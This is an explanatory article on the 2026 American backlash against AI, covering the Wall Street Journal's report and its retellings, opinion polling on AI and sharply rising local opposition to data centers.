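# The American backlash against AI in 2026 and the Wall Street Journal report that described it

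## What the Wall Street Journal reported and how other outlets retold it

The American backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad, loosely organized public opposition to AI products, the companies behind them and their data centers. It drew national attention in the spring of 2026. Its supporters come from different parties and have different grievances: some resent their electricity bills, some fear for their jobs or their children, and some live near proposed data center sites. On May 19, 2026, the Wall Street Journal described the movement in "The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam", by Amrith Ramkumar, Katherine Blunt and Lindsay Ellis. Other outlets published condensed versions within days, and a columnist in Hong Kong was still using the article's word "rebellion" in June.

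The Journal's main claim was that Americans were turning against AI at a speed that pollsters and historians called all but unprecedented. *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026), a short post on the politics site Political Wire, reproduces two paragraphs that outline the argument. Industry executives had said that their technology would become popular by improving people's lives, yet repeated polls in recent weeks had found overwhelming concern. Consumers resented jumps in energy prices, which the spread of data centers had made worse. Workers feared widespread job losses, and parents worried about their children's education and mental health. The Journal wrote that in recent months the anger had brought protests, "swayed election results and spurred isolated acts of violence".

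A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software. AI companies need data centers to develop their models, the programs behind products such as the chatbot ChatGPT, and to answer users' questions. The largest, known as hyperscale data centers, often draw as much electricity as a city. The industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. Opponents often ask for a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building data centers. Most moratoriums are local, but Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers.

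The terms "midterms" and "super PAC" also recur in the coverage. The midterms are the elections on November 3, 2026 for Congress and many state and local offices, halfway through the president's term. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. AI companies and their investors favored super PACs in 2026.

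### The evidence in the Journal report

The fullest retelling, Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*, starts with two graduation speeches. Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, had a similar reception at the University of Central Florida.

The Journal then cited a poll by a team at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. Among founders of technology companies, 77% wanted the country to speed up AI innovation "as quickly as possible", while only about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats did. Most later versions of the story based their claim about the speed of the backlash on a quote from Gregory Ferenstein, who worked on the poll: "I don't think I've ever seen something intensify this quickly." Josh Hawley,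 a Republican senator from Missouri who has proposed bills on data centers and AI companies, told the Journal that people felt "under siege".

The Wall Street Journal then describes two attacks. In April, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Days earlier, someone in Indianapolis fired 13 shots at the front door of a city councilman who had backed a data center project.

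The political evidence is mostly local. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four city council members who had approved a $6 billion data center a week earlier. Dozens of communities were trying to ban new facilities. Facebook groups opposed to data centers had grown from about 90,000 members in December to 360,000. Some candidates for Congress, including Memphis Democrat Justin Pearson, had made the issue central to their campaigns. The Journal took its national figures from Data Center Watch, which found that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects valued at $156 billion. A record 20 cancellations followed in the first quarter of 2026.

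Raw Story's version ends with the industry's response. Companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to fight the backlash, because tens of billions in investors' money depended on access to ever more computing power. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the backlash on "doomers" (people who warn that AI could destroy humanity), anger around social media and negative news coverage. One executive called the opponents "cave people". Ernest Popescu, who runs a data center company in Indianapolis, was more rueful and described "a disconnect" between the industry's message and what was happening outside.

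### Earlier coverage in April and May

Anyone who had followed the subject since April would have recognized much of this. The New York Times had published its article on a backlash "from Indiana to Idaho" by April 30, when IFP (2026), a news digest at New York University, listed it. The article focused on people new to politics. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, took up the issue after hearing that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly ended a marriage. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, learned that a developer had approval for a data center 300 yards from their home, one that would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day. Bart Snyder sued to stop it and paid for a campaign to unseat three officials who had supported it. The Snyders describe themselves as "hard-core Republicans" and say they will now work with anyone who opposes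 data centers.

The Miami Herald text also gives some figures for the scale of the "rebellion." Jack Gardner, a musician in Boise, Idaho, and Cathryn Gardner, a music teacher, founded a local branch of PauseAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt AI development. Cathryn Gardner compared its rise to exponential growth. The branch had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition. It was one of about 30 active groups, and PauseAI gets some of its money from supporters of effective altruism, a philosophical movement long interested in the dangers of AI. The Times thus reported both sides of a dispute that recurs in later coverage. Industry figures blame the backlash on doomers and on people who object to any building near their homes, while many of the people involved had never been called doomers before.

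Commentators took up the subject in the first half of May. David Wallace-Wells argued in a Times opinion essay of May 8 that many Americans, already worried about data centers and jobs, had begun to see the biggest AI companies as a new oligarchy. The blog post *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026) quotes the passage. On May 13, The Atlantic published *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), in which Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that many Americans, judging from the past 20 years of technology, doubted they would be among the winners from AI. On that view, better messaging from the companies would not help much.

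On May 17 the news site Axios published *An AI hate wave is here*, the piece closest in substance to the Journal's. It opened by saying that if AI were running for office, it "would be losing in a landslide". It covered Caulfield's speech, the record number of canceled data centers, and polls in which large majorities of both parties thought AI was advancing too fast. Axios wrote more about money than the outlets that retold the Journal's report. It reported that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had called public resistance a "binding constraint" on building data centers, and that the investment bank Jefferies had told clients the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* repeated the point about confidence and credited Axios.

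Neither the Times nor Axios included the vote in Festus, the shooting in Indianapolis, the growth of the Facebook groups or the Stanford and Berkeley poll. The Journal combined these with the speeches and the attack on Altman's home, and added the historical claim that hardly anything had ever turned so fast. That claim gave the article its force, but other outlets repeated it less precisely than any other part.

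### How the retellings changed the story

The clearest error is in the full headline of Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, which says the rebellion "cost the industry $156 billion". The article itself correctly says that local opposition blocked or delayed 48 projects valued at that amount. The figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated*, which adds up the publicly disclosed values of the projects. It therefore measures planned spending, and it includes a project's full value whether the project was blocked or only delayed. A company keeps the money it has not yet spent and may build later or somewhere else. Its loss is what it has already paid for land, plans and lawyers, plus the cost of waiting, and the $156 billion does not measure that. The total is also approximate, since the same Data Center Watch page gives the sum for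 2025 once as $152 billion and once as at least $156 billion.

A local victory against a data center may not last. The day before the Journal report, Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, had voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began a few weeks later anyway.

Entrepreneur also left the source of a second number unclear. It mentioned 20 further cancellations in early 2026 right after crediting Data Center Watch, so a reader would assume that both figures came from there. Axios had credited the record quarter to another tracking service, Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch counts delays as well as cancellations, and its figure for the quarter is at least 75 projects.

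The Entrepreneur article also exaggerated the violence. It turned one attack on Altman's home into Molotov cocktails at "CEO homes", and one councilman's door in Indianapolis into "city councilmen's doors". It also dropped the word "allegedly". The Journal had described the acts as "isolated", but a reader of Entrepreneur would picture a campaign. Raw Story kept both incidents in the singular but introduced them as anger that had shown itself in "increasingly alarming ways", though two events a few days apart are weak evidence of a trend.

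Raw Story described industry giants as "panicking" in its own headline, but the quotations in the article don't support that. Lehane sounds annoyed, Popescu sounds candid, and the executive who made the "cave people" remark sounds contemptuous. The campaign spending does point to real alarm in some parts of the industry, so the word is an exaggeration that has some basis. But two days earlier, Axios had found that executives at several leading AI companies were surprised to hear of the public's dislike. Rahul Vohra, who runs an AI email company, answered a question about poor polling with "We don't really see that."

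A more consequential change was in how important the retellings made AI seem in politics. Raw Story called anxiety about AI "a dominant political issue", and none of the retellings kept the qualification that AI still trailed the economy and immigration. Pollsters separate what people think about a subject from its issue priority, meaning how important people say it is compared with other subjects. Someone can dislike AI intensely and still vote on the price of groceries. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides from David Shor's polling firm, ranks AI 29th out of 39 issues but also shows, on the same slide, that it rose in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported both facts, but under a line about AI being a bigger election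 issue than guns, climate change or abortion. These findings are consistent, but a writer who reports only the rank or only the rise can make AI look marginal or decisive.

The claim about speed lost precision in a similar way. Entrepreneur wrote that pollsters called the shift from curiosity to hostility unprecedented, and Raw Story used the same word in its headline and first sentence. Both left out the historians. Ferenstein is the only person either outlet names or quotes on speed, and he was describing what he remembered seeing himself.

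Newser, a site that summarizes other outlets' articles, went further on May 24, writing in *Americans Are Pushing Back at Latest 'Political Villain'* (2026) that support for rapid AI development "has plunged", with Democrats wary and only tech founders strongly in favor. The Stanford and Berkeley poll matches that description of the groups, but it does not establish a drop in support, because the figures in Raw Story's account compare Democrats, Republicans and founders at only one point in time. Other surveys may well show a drop, but Newser cited none.

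Newser also mixed its sources. It took the "political villain" in its title from the business site Quartz, and a closing detail about critics who turn to prayer from Bloomberg. In between, it gives several facts that Raw Story does not have, without naming an outlet: the Texas agriculture commissioner wanted a halt to new hyperscale centers because of the strain on the grid and the costs to farmers, and activists from Michigan to Tennessee were fighting projects tied to Oracle and to Elon Musk's company xAI. A reader cannot tell from the text which of these the Journal reported. In Raw Story's version, Lehane blamed "social-media anger", while in Newser's he blamed an existing distrust of social media. Raw Story's wording would mean that angry posts turned people against AI, and Newser's that people who felt let down by Facebook now expected the same from chatbots.

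The table compares what four outlets did with the main items.

| Item in the Journal report | Raw Story | Entrepreneur | Newser | The Standard (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booed speeches | Schmidt and Caulfield | No names | Schmidt only | Schmidt and Caulfield |
| Stanford and Berkeley poll | Figures for three groups | Absent | No figures; support "has plunged" | Absent |
| Two attacks | One home, one door | Several homes, several doors | One home, one door | Absent |
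| Festus vote | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| $156 billion | Value of projects blocked or delayed | A cost in the headline, a value in the text | "More than $150 billion", delayed or scrapped | Absent |
| Lehane's explanation | Doomers, social-media anger, coverage | Doomers and coverage | Doomers, distrust of social media, coverage | Absent |
| Industry's campaign money | Hundreds of millions | Hundreds of millions | Hundreds of millions | Hundreds of millions |

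The last column, by Michael Chugani, appeared in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Chugani credited the Journal with the "rebellion" phrase but took little else from its report beyond the speeches and the campaign money. His figures came from a Gallup poll of young people and a Stanford study of 30 countries, in which Americans had the least faith in their leaders' ability to regulate AI properly. He also explained that this was not an armed rebellion against an unpopular government, a clarification that an American editor would probably have thought unnecessary. He left out the attacks and the Festus vote, and focused on anxious graduates and a government that would not regulate AI.

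At least one similar article that week was not based on the Journal's. The conservative site PJ Media published a piece on the same day that never names the Journal. It takes whole passages from Axios, including the paragraph labels "Threat level" and "Reality check", and combines them with an essay by the technology writer Tim Requarth on whether a tool extends a human skill or replaces it, as satellite navigation did for Inuit hunters. PJ Media's claim that 70% of people under 30 have negative views of AI is doubtful, because Axios has no such number. Axios does report that just over 70% of Americans of all ages think AI is advancing too quickly, which may be the source of PJ Media's figure. PJ Media also left out Axios' note that opinion worldwide had become slightly more favorable, with 59% expecting more good than harm from AI in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier.

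The Star's *From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026), published in Malaysia on May 20, opened in a similar way, with booed speakers and then voters in revolt against data centers. It added that some Trump administration officials who favored AI had started to retreat. Articles like these partly confirm the Journal report, since the boos and the local votes were public events that any reporter could cover. The numbers have fewer independent sources than the amount of coverage suggests. Fortune, the Journal, Entrepreneur and Raw Story all got the $156 billion figure from the same project, so their agreement doesn't make it more reliable.

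### Claims open to test

Stripped of the retellers' changes, the Journal report leaves a set of claims that polls, public records and later events can check:

- Americans turned against AI with a speed that has few precedents. Polls that repeat the same question over several years can test this, as can comparisons with earlier technologies.
- The spread of data centers worsened a rise in energy prices. Utility filings and electricity prices in different regions bear on it.
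- Workers fear widespread job losses, and executives have attributed steep layoffs to AI. The fear is a matter for surveys. Whether AI caused the layoffs is a separate matter, for employment data.
- Parents worry that AI undermines education and harms children's mental health.
- Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects valued at $156 billion in 2025, with a record number of cancellations in early 2026. The test is what became of the individual projects.
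- The anger swayed election results. In May the main example was a city council in Missouri; the midterms offered a far larger trial.
- The anger spurred isolated acts of violence. Police and court records can show what the attackers wanted, where anyone has identified them.
- The industry was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to fight the backlash. Super PACs must disclose their spending, so the amounts and the results are on record.
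- According to Lehane, talk of AI "from a fear perspective" drives the fear. The rival explanation is that people are reacting to their own bills, jobs and children, and the two predict different responses to a friendlier message.

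## How fast opinion of AI changed

The Journal described how fast opinion of AI had soured, and it also reported that political analysts thought AI's rise as a political issue was unprecedented. These claims need to be tested separately. Both appear in the long extract that a management consultant posted under the initials JL (2026), in *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth*.

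Polls support the Journal's report more on how quickly AI became important to voters than on how quickly dislike of it grew. AI rose quickly on voters' lists of issues, though from a very low starting point. On the longest-running measure of dislike, nearly all of the change had happened by the summer of 2023.

### The jump of 2023

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans much the same question about AI since 2021. Respondents say whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the full series.

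| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and few people had tried it. Less than eight months later, concern had risen 14 points. It has hardly moved since, and a survey taken a month after the Journal report found the same level as in 2023. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, and later versions dropped that description. But concern rose only one point between 2021 and 2022, so the new wording can't explain the later jump.

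Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern among adults under 30 rising from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and concern among people aged 50 to 64 falling from 59% to 47%. The other two age groups ended within three points of their 2023 levels. A reporter who watched students boo a graduation speaker in May 2026 was therefore seeing the only age group whose concern had clearly kept rising.

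Some of the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance. Pew's figure, for example, rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. The standard error of a percentage, which measures how far it tends to stray by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people interviewed. It is 0.71 points for the 5,023 people interviewed in 2025 and 0.85 points for the 3,488 interviewed in 2026. The standard error of the difference is √(0.71² + 0.85²), or about 1.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about ±2.2 points, which is larger than the 2-point rise.

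The true margin is a little wider because pollsters weight their samples, counting some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population. This weighting adds noise. Pew gives a margin of ±1.8 points for its 2026 survey, while the simple formula would give ±1.7. An adjustment that small could not account for the 14-point change in 2023.

### Polls that found a more recent fall

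Other pollsters did record a change after 2023. YouGov, an online polling company, found that negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026, as Axios reported. Pew found no change over nearly the same period. The questions differ, which may explain part of the gap. YouGov has often asked what AI will do to society, while Pew asks how its use in daily life makes people feel. People can become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society without feeling differently about its use in daily life. YouGov (2025) found a similar split in an earlier round of polling. Since March of that year, the share of people who expected AI to have a bad effect on society had risen, but the share who thought it would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen.

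Some of the growth in worry about AI came from liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Democrats were also more worried than Republicans in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The turn against AI in these polls was a change in the national average, and conservatives as a group did not become more worried about extinction.

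The steepest recent fall was recorded by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the share of people with a favorable view of AI fell from 49% in December 2025 to 42% in September 2026, while the unfavorable share rose from 41% to 51%. Net favorability, the favorable share minus the unfavorable share, therefore fell 17 points, from +8 to −9. A net figure makes a change look larger, because a person who switches from favorable to unfavorable counts twice. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error on a change in net favorability would be a little over 8 points if each poll had about 1,000 respondents.

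Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share had been 40% in 2023, so what looks like a sudden turn against AI when measured from 2025 was a return to roughly the level of three years earlier.

The best test of how opinion changed in the spring of 2026 is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. Of these, 1,241 people took part both times, which removes much of the random variation that comes from comparing different samples. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4,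 so opinion may have been flat or slightly improving, but a large rise in pessimism is unlikely. The same people did, however, become much more hostile to data centers near their homes.

In September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had first asked the question in March, so the "new high" was the highest figure in only six months of polling. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about as large, the margin of error on the change would be close to 4 points, which is more than the 3-point rise. The September poll also found firmer evidence of mistrust, with 55% thinking that slowing AI development would be good and only 13% thinking it would be bad.

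These polls suggest a large shift in 2023 and a smaller, less certain one between 2025 and 2026. The Navigator and YouGov polls best support the Journal's account of how fast opinion changed. Pew and Annenberg, which use random samples, found little or no national change since 2023 or during the spring.

### What the question and the sample do to the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys for the statistics website Our World in Data. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The size of the gap varied widely, partly because only some surveys let people choose a middle answer.

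| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Negative answers for each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | None | 34% | 1.6 |
| Ipsos, October | 57% | None | 42% | 1.4 |

The negative shares in the Pew and Ipsos rows differ by only 5 points, but the positive shares differ by 33. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that many people in the middle would call AI good if they had to pick a side. An article that says worried Americans outnumber excited ones almost six to one is accurate about Pew's question but gives a poor idea of how the country would divide on a yes-or-no choice.

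In April 2025, 36% of the people who answered YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) expected AI to have positive effects on society. In March 2026, 16% did in a poll by YouGov and The Economist (YouGov, 2026). Nobody can tell from these two polls how much of the 20-point difference was a change of mind, because they offered different middle answers. In the earlier poll, the middle answer was that the effects would be neither positive nor negative, and 15% chose it. The later poll let people say that good and bad effects would be equal, and 27% did.

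Blue Rose Research, the Democratic-aligned firm whose issue ranking the Journal cited, showed a similar pair of results on one slide. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Asked about AI's future development, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The answers printed for the question about society add up to only 86%, so the slide probably leaves out a middle option.

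How pollsters find people also matters. For a probability sample, they pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses or possible phone numbers. Quinnipiac dialed random phone numbers, and the other four surveys in Roser's table used panels recruited mostly by sending invitations to randomly chosen addresses. People join an opt-in panel themselves, usually through a website. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to get the right mix of ages and education levels, but they cannot weight for whatever made people sign up. This could matter a good deal for questions about AI, since people who answer web surveys probably spend more time online than other people.

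Roser excluded opt-in polls and gave an extreme example of their errors. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3% agreed. This is a good reason to distrust an opt-in poll's estimate of how many people hold a view, but a weaker reason to ignore a trend, because a panel with the same bias in 2023 and 2026 can still show a change. YouGov's panel is opt-in and Blue Rose used web panels, so their trends deserve more trust than their exact percentages.

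### How unpopular AI had become

However fast opinion changed, AI was unpopular in 2026. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March and found that 26% had positive feelings about AI, 46% had negative feelings and 27% were neutral. Fifty-seven percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the reverse.

The Journal report included a podcast remark by Dylan Patel, who runs the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, that AI was less popular than politicians and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. On NBC's net ratings he was right, though only just for ICE. AI stood at −20 and ICE at −18, a difference well within the poll's error. Donald Trump stood at −12 and Kamala Harris at −17. But 56% of voters had negative feelings about ICE, ten points more than about AI. Most voters either supported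 or opposed ICE, while AI had few enthusiasts and many voters had not made up their minds about it.

NBC's ratings of AI, like the Stanford and Berkeley poll, measure opinion at only one point in time. The poll's question is also narrower than it looks, because people can be happy using AI and still not want America to accelerate it "as quickly as possible".

Polls in the autumn found similar levels. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Later that month, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Overall, 17% called it extremely bad and 2% extremely good. But among Republicans,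 51% thought AI was good for society and 47% thought it was bad.

In their poll, ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos also asked people whether AI was good or bad for them personally, and 50% said good while 49% said bad. So at least some Americans think AI helps them but harms the country, which helps explain how a product can gain customers while its reputation suffers.

### More users, fewer admirers

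Industry executives had expected AI to become popular as people used it. NBC found that 56% of registered voters had recently used a tool such as ChatGPT, compared with 48% in December 2025 and 53% in August 2025. The two earlier figures come from CNBC polls of all adults, so the rise is less certain than it looks. In Navigator's September poll, 55% used AI at least once a week. (The summary at the top of Boudreau's report gives this as once a day, but only 19% said they used it several times a day, and the detailed results say weekly.)

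Annenberg found no growth in AI use. Between its two rounds of interviews, the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. It would take a third round to tell whether this was a summer lull or a lasting decline. The claim that use is rising steadily while approval falls is therefore only partly supported. The polls do agree that more than half the country uses AI and that a large part of the country, including users, has a low opinion of it.

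Frequent users of AI think better of it than other people do. In Annenberg's summer round, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, and 9% expected a positive one. Heavy users split evenly, with 29% expecting a positive effect and 29% a negative one, even though they had had the most chance to see AI improve their lives. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like AI may use it more. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

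In the spring round of the same survey, medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to have a good effect (57%) than a bad one (16%). People were most pessimistic about personal privacy, with 69% expecting harm and 6% expecting improvement.

### How high people rank AI as an issue

The Journal bases its claim about importance on the Blue Rose ranking of 39 issues. AI rose fastest in that ranking but was only 29th, and an issue ranked that low has plenty of room to rise.

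In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who said the president and Congress should make AI a priority also rose fast but stayed low, going from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026. Far more people, 60%, named inflation and living costs, while 44% named the economy and jobs and 38% named healthcare. These shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently name several issues.

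Asking voters for only their top issues produces a lower number. In late May and early June, just after the Journal report, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters for their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. In the same poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only about 2 points of that 27% named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, almost the same share as among all voters, so believing that AI could kill everyone had almost no connection with giving it political priority. The remaining 25% are the voters in the headline of The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), though "don't care" is too strong, because a voter may care about a third or fourth issue.

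In March, NBC asked voters for the most important issue facing the country and did not list AI among the options. The nine it offered ranged from inflation to abortion, and only 1% of voters volunteered something else. The omission suggests that the pollsters did not expect many voters to choose AI, and it means that the question could not have picked up much concern about AI even if it existed. At the end of October, five days before the midterms, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

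AI's low ranking may not last. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compared AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Jain said polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain expects opinion of AI to shift in a similar way if its dangers stop being theoretical. This is a reasonable guess about how fast opinion could change, but not evidence that opinion had already changed. Jain also said that anyone claiming to know the political implications of AI was lying.

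### The dispute over Blue Rose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favors the technology industry, accused Blue Rose of passing off Democratic campaign material as research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* points to the last slide of the firm's report, which measures how much different kinds of video increase support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism increased it most. One sample script included a forecast, which ITIF called baseless, that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

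ITIF also objected to the questions. In one, respondents chose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the expense of technology companies' profits, and encouraging those companies to innovate, even if that eliminated American jobs. They preferred helping the workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that this question is loaded. It leaves out the possibility that innovation creates jobs or raises wages, and few people would say they side with profits against workers.

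Other parts of the criticism are weaker. ITIF wrote that Blue Rose had buried its most balanced result, the 44% to 41% split on the future of AI, but that result is on the same slide as the more alarming ones. ITIF also said that Blue Rose had primed people with talk of a rigged economy before measuring their views. The dates on the slides don't support this, since Blue Rose asked in December 2025 whether America was rigged for the elite, and its dated AI questions come from separate surveys in January and March 2026. The phrase "already rigged for the elite" appears in the report's summary, which is the firm's own commentary.

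ITIF never mentions the issue ranking, which is the only part of Blue Rose's report that the Journal used. A firm that wanted to sell Democrats on AI as a campaign theme would have had little reason to make up a ranking that put AI 29th. Such a firm would benefit more from the claim that AI rose fastest, so that claim needs outside support. Navigator found an increase from 7% to 16%, which provides some support, but Navigator is on the same side of politics. Blue Rose compared 39 issues over one year, and neither organization has shown that AI rose faster than any issue ever had.

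### Fast compared with what

The Journal's report cites no historian and makes no comparison with the past to support the word "unprecedented", and earlier cases of opinion falling quickly are easy to find. CBS News polls showed support for building more nuclear power plants falling from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019.

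Opinion on immigration has also changed quickly. In September 2024, voters told NBC by 50% to 43% that immigration helped the country more than it hurt. By March 2026 the margin was 60% to 32%, a net change of 21 points in 18 months. The 17-point drop that Navigator found for AI was smaller but took half as long.

These comparisons are rough because the questions differ and two polls taken far apart can't show when opinion changed between them. Support for nuclear power may have fallen gradually over two years, or it may have fallen within weeks of the accident, faster than any change in the AI polls. Measured the same way, Pew's 14-point jump in concern about AI took less than eight months, which compares well with these examples. If any change in general opinion of AI could be called nearly unprecedented, it was that one, and it happened three years before the Journal's article.

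Ferenstein's remark that he had never seen anything intensify so quickly could still be fair if he meant how strongly people felt or what they were willing to do about it. The largest change in any of these polls was in opposition to a data center in one's own community, which rose from 32% to 58% in nine months in Navigator's surveys.

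## Why data centers became the main target

Between the spring and summer of 2026, people in the Annenberg survey hardly changed their minds about AI, but many turned against data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, the largest shift on any AI question in the survey. In Navigator's polls, which Boudreau reported, opposition to a local data center rose 26 points, while the share with an unfavorable view of AI rose 10. Strong opposition more than doubled, from 17% to 36%.

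Heatmap Pro has asked registered voters the same question about a data center near their homes since August 2025. Opposition rose from 42% in the first survey to 51% in February and 71% in May, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. It reached 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). NationofChange reports a 33-point rise in opposition over a year. Gizmodo's net swing of 49 points in nine months is larger because it also counts the fall in support.

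Two other pollsters found similar changes. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), voters' opposition to data centers in their local area rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share opposed to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

| Poll | First result | Latest result | Average rise per month |
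|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 26%, March 2025 | 65%, April 2026 | 3.0 points |
| Heatmap Pro | 42%, August 2025 | 75%, August 2026 | 2.8 points |
| Navigator | 32%, December 2025 | 58%, September 2026 | 2.9 points |
| POLITICO | 28%, January 2026 | 50%, October 2026 | 2.4 points |
| Annenberg | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | 3.0 points |

The five pollsters' latest results differ by as much as 25 points, but all of them found opposition growing by an average of 2.4 to 3 points a month. The growth was sometimes uneven. Heatmap Pro recorded a rise of 20 points between February and May, but only 4 between May and August.

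Opinion could move this fast partly because many Americans began the year knowing little about data centers and without a settled opinion of them. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 8,512 adults in January. A quarter had heard nothing about data centers, and half had heard only a little. Among people who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of people who had heard a little. News coverage may have turned people against data centers, or opponents may have followed the news more closely.

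### What Gallup found

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026, in telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,000 adults. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building one in their area, including 48% strongly opposed, and that 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

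The two questions have the same structure and the same four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, but their full wording (Gallup, 2026) gives each building a different purpose. The nuclear plant would help provide the country's electricity, and the data center would support AI technology. Nearly everyone wants electricity, while many people don't want more AI, so the 18-point gap may reflect dislike of AI as well as of data centers.

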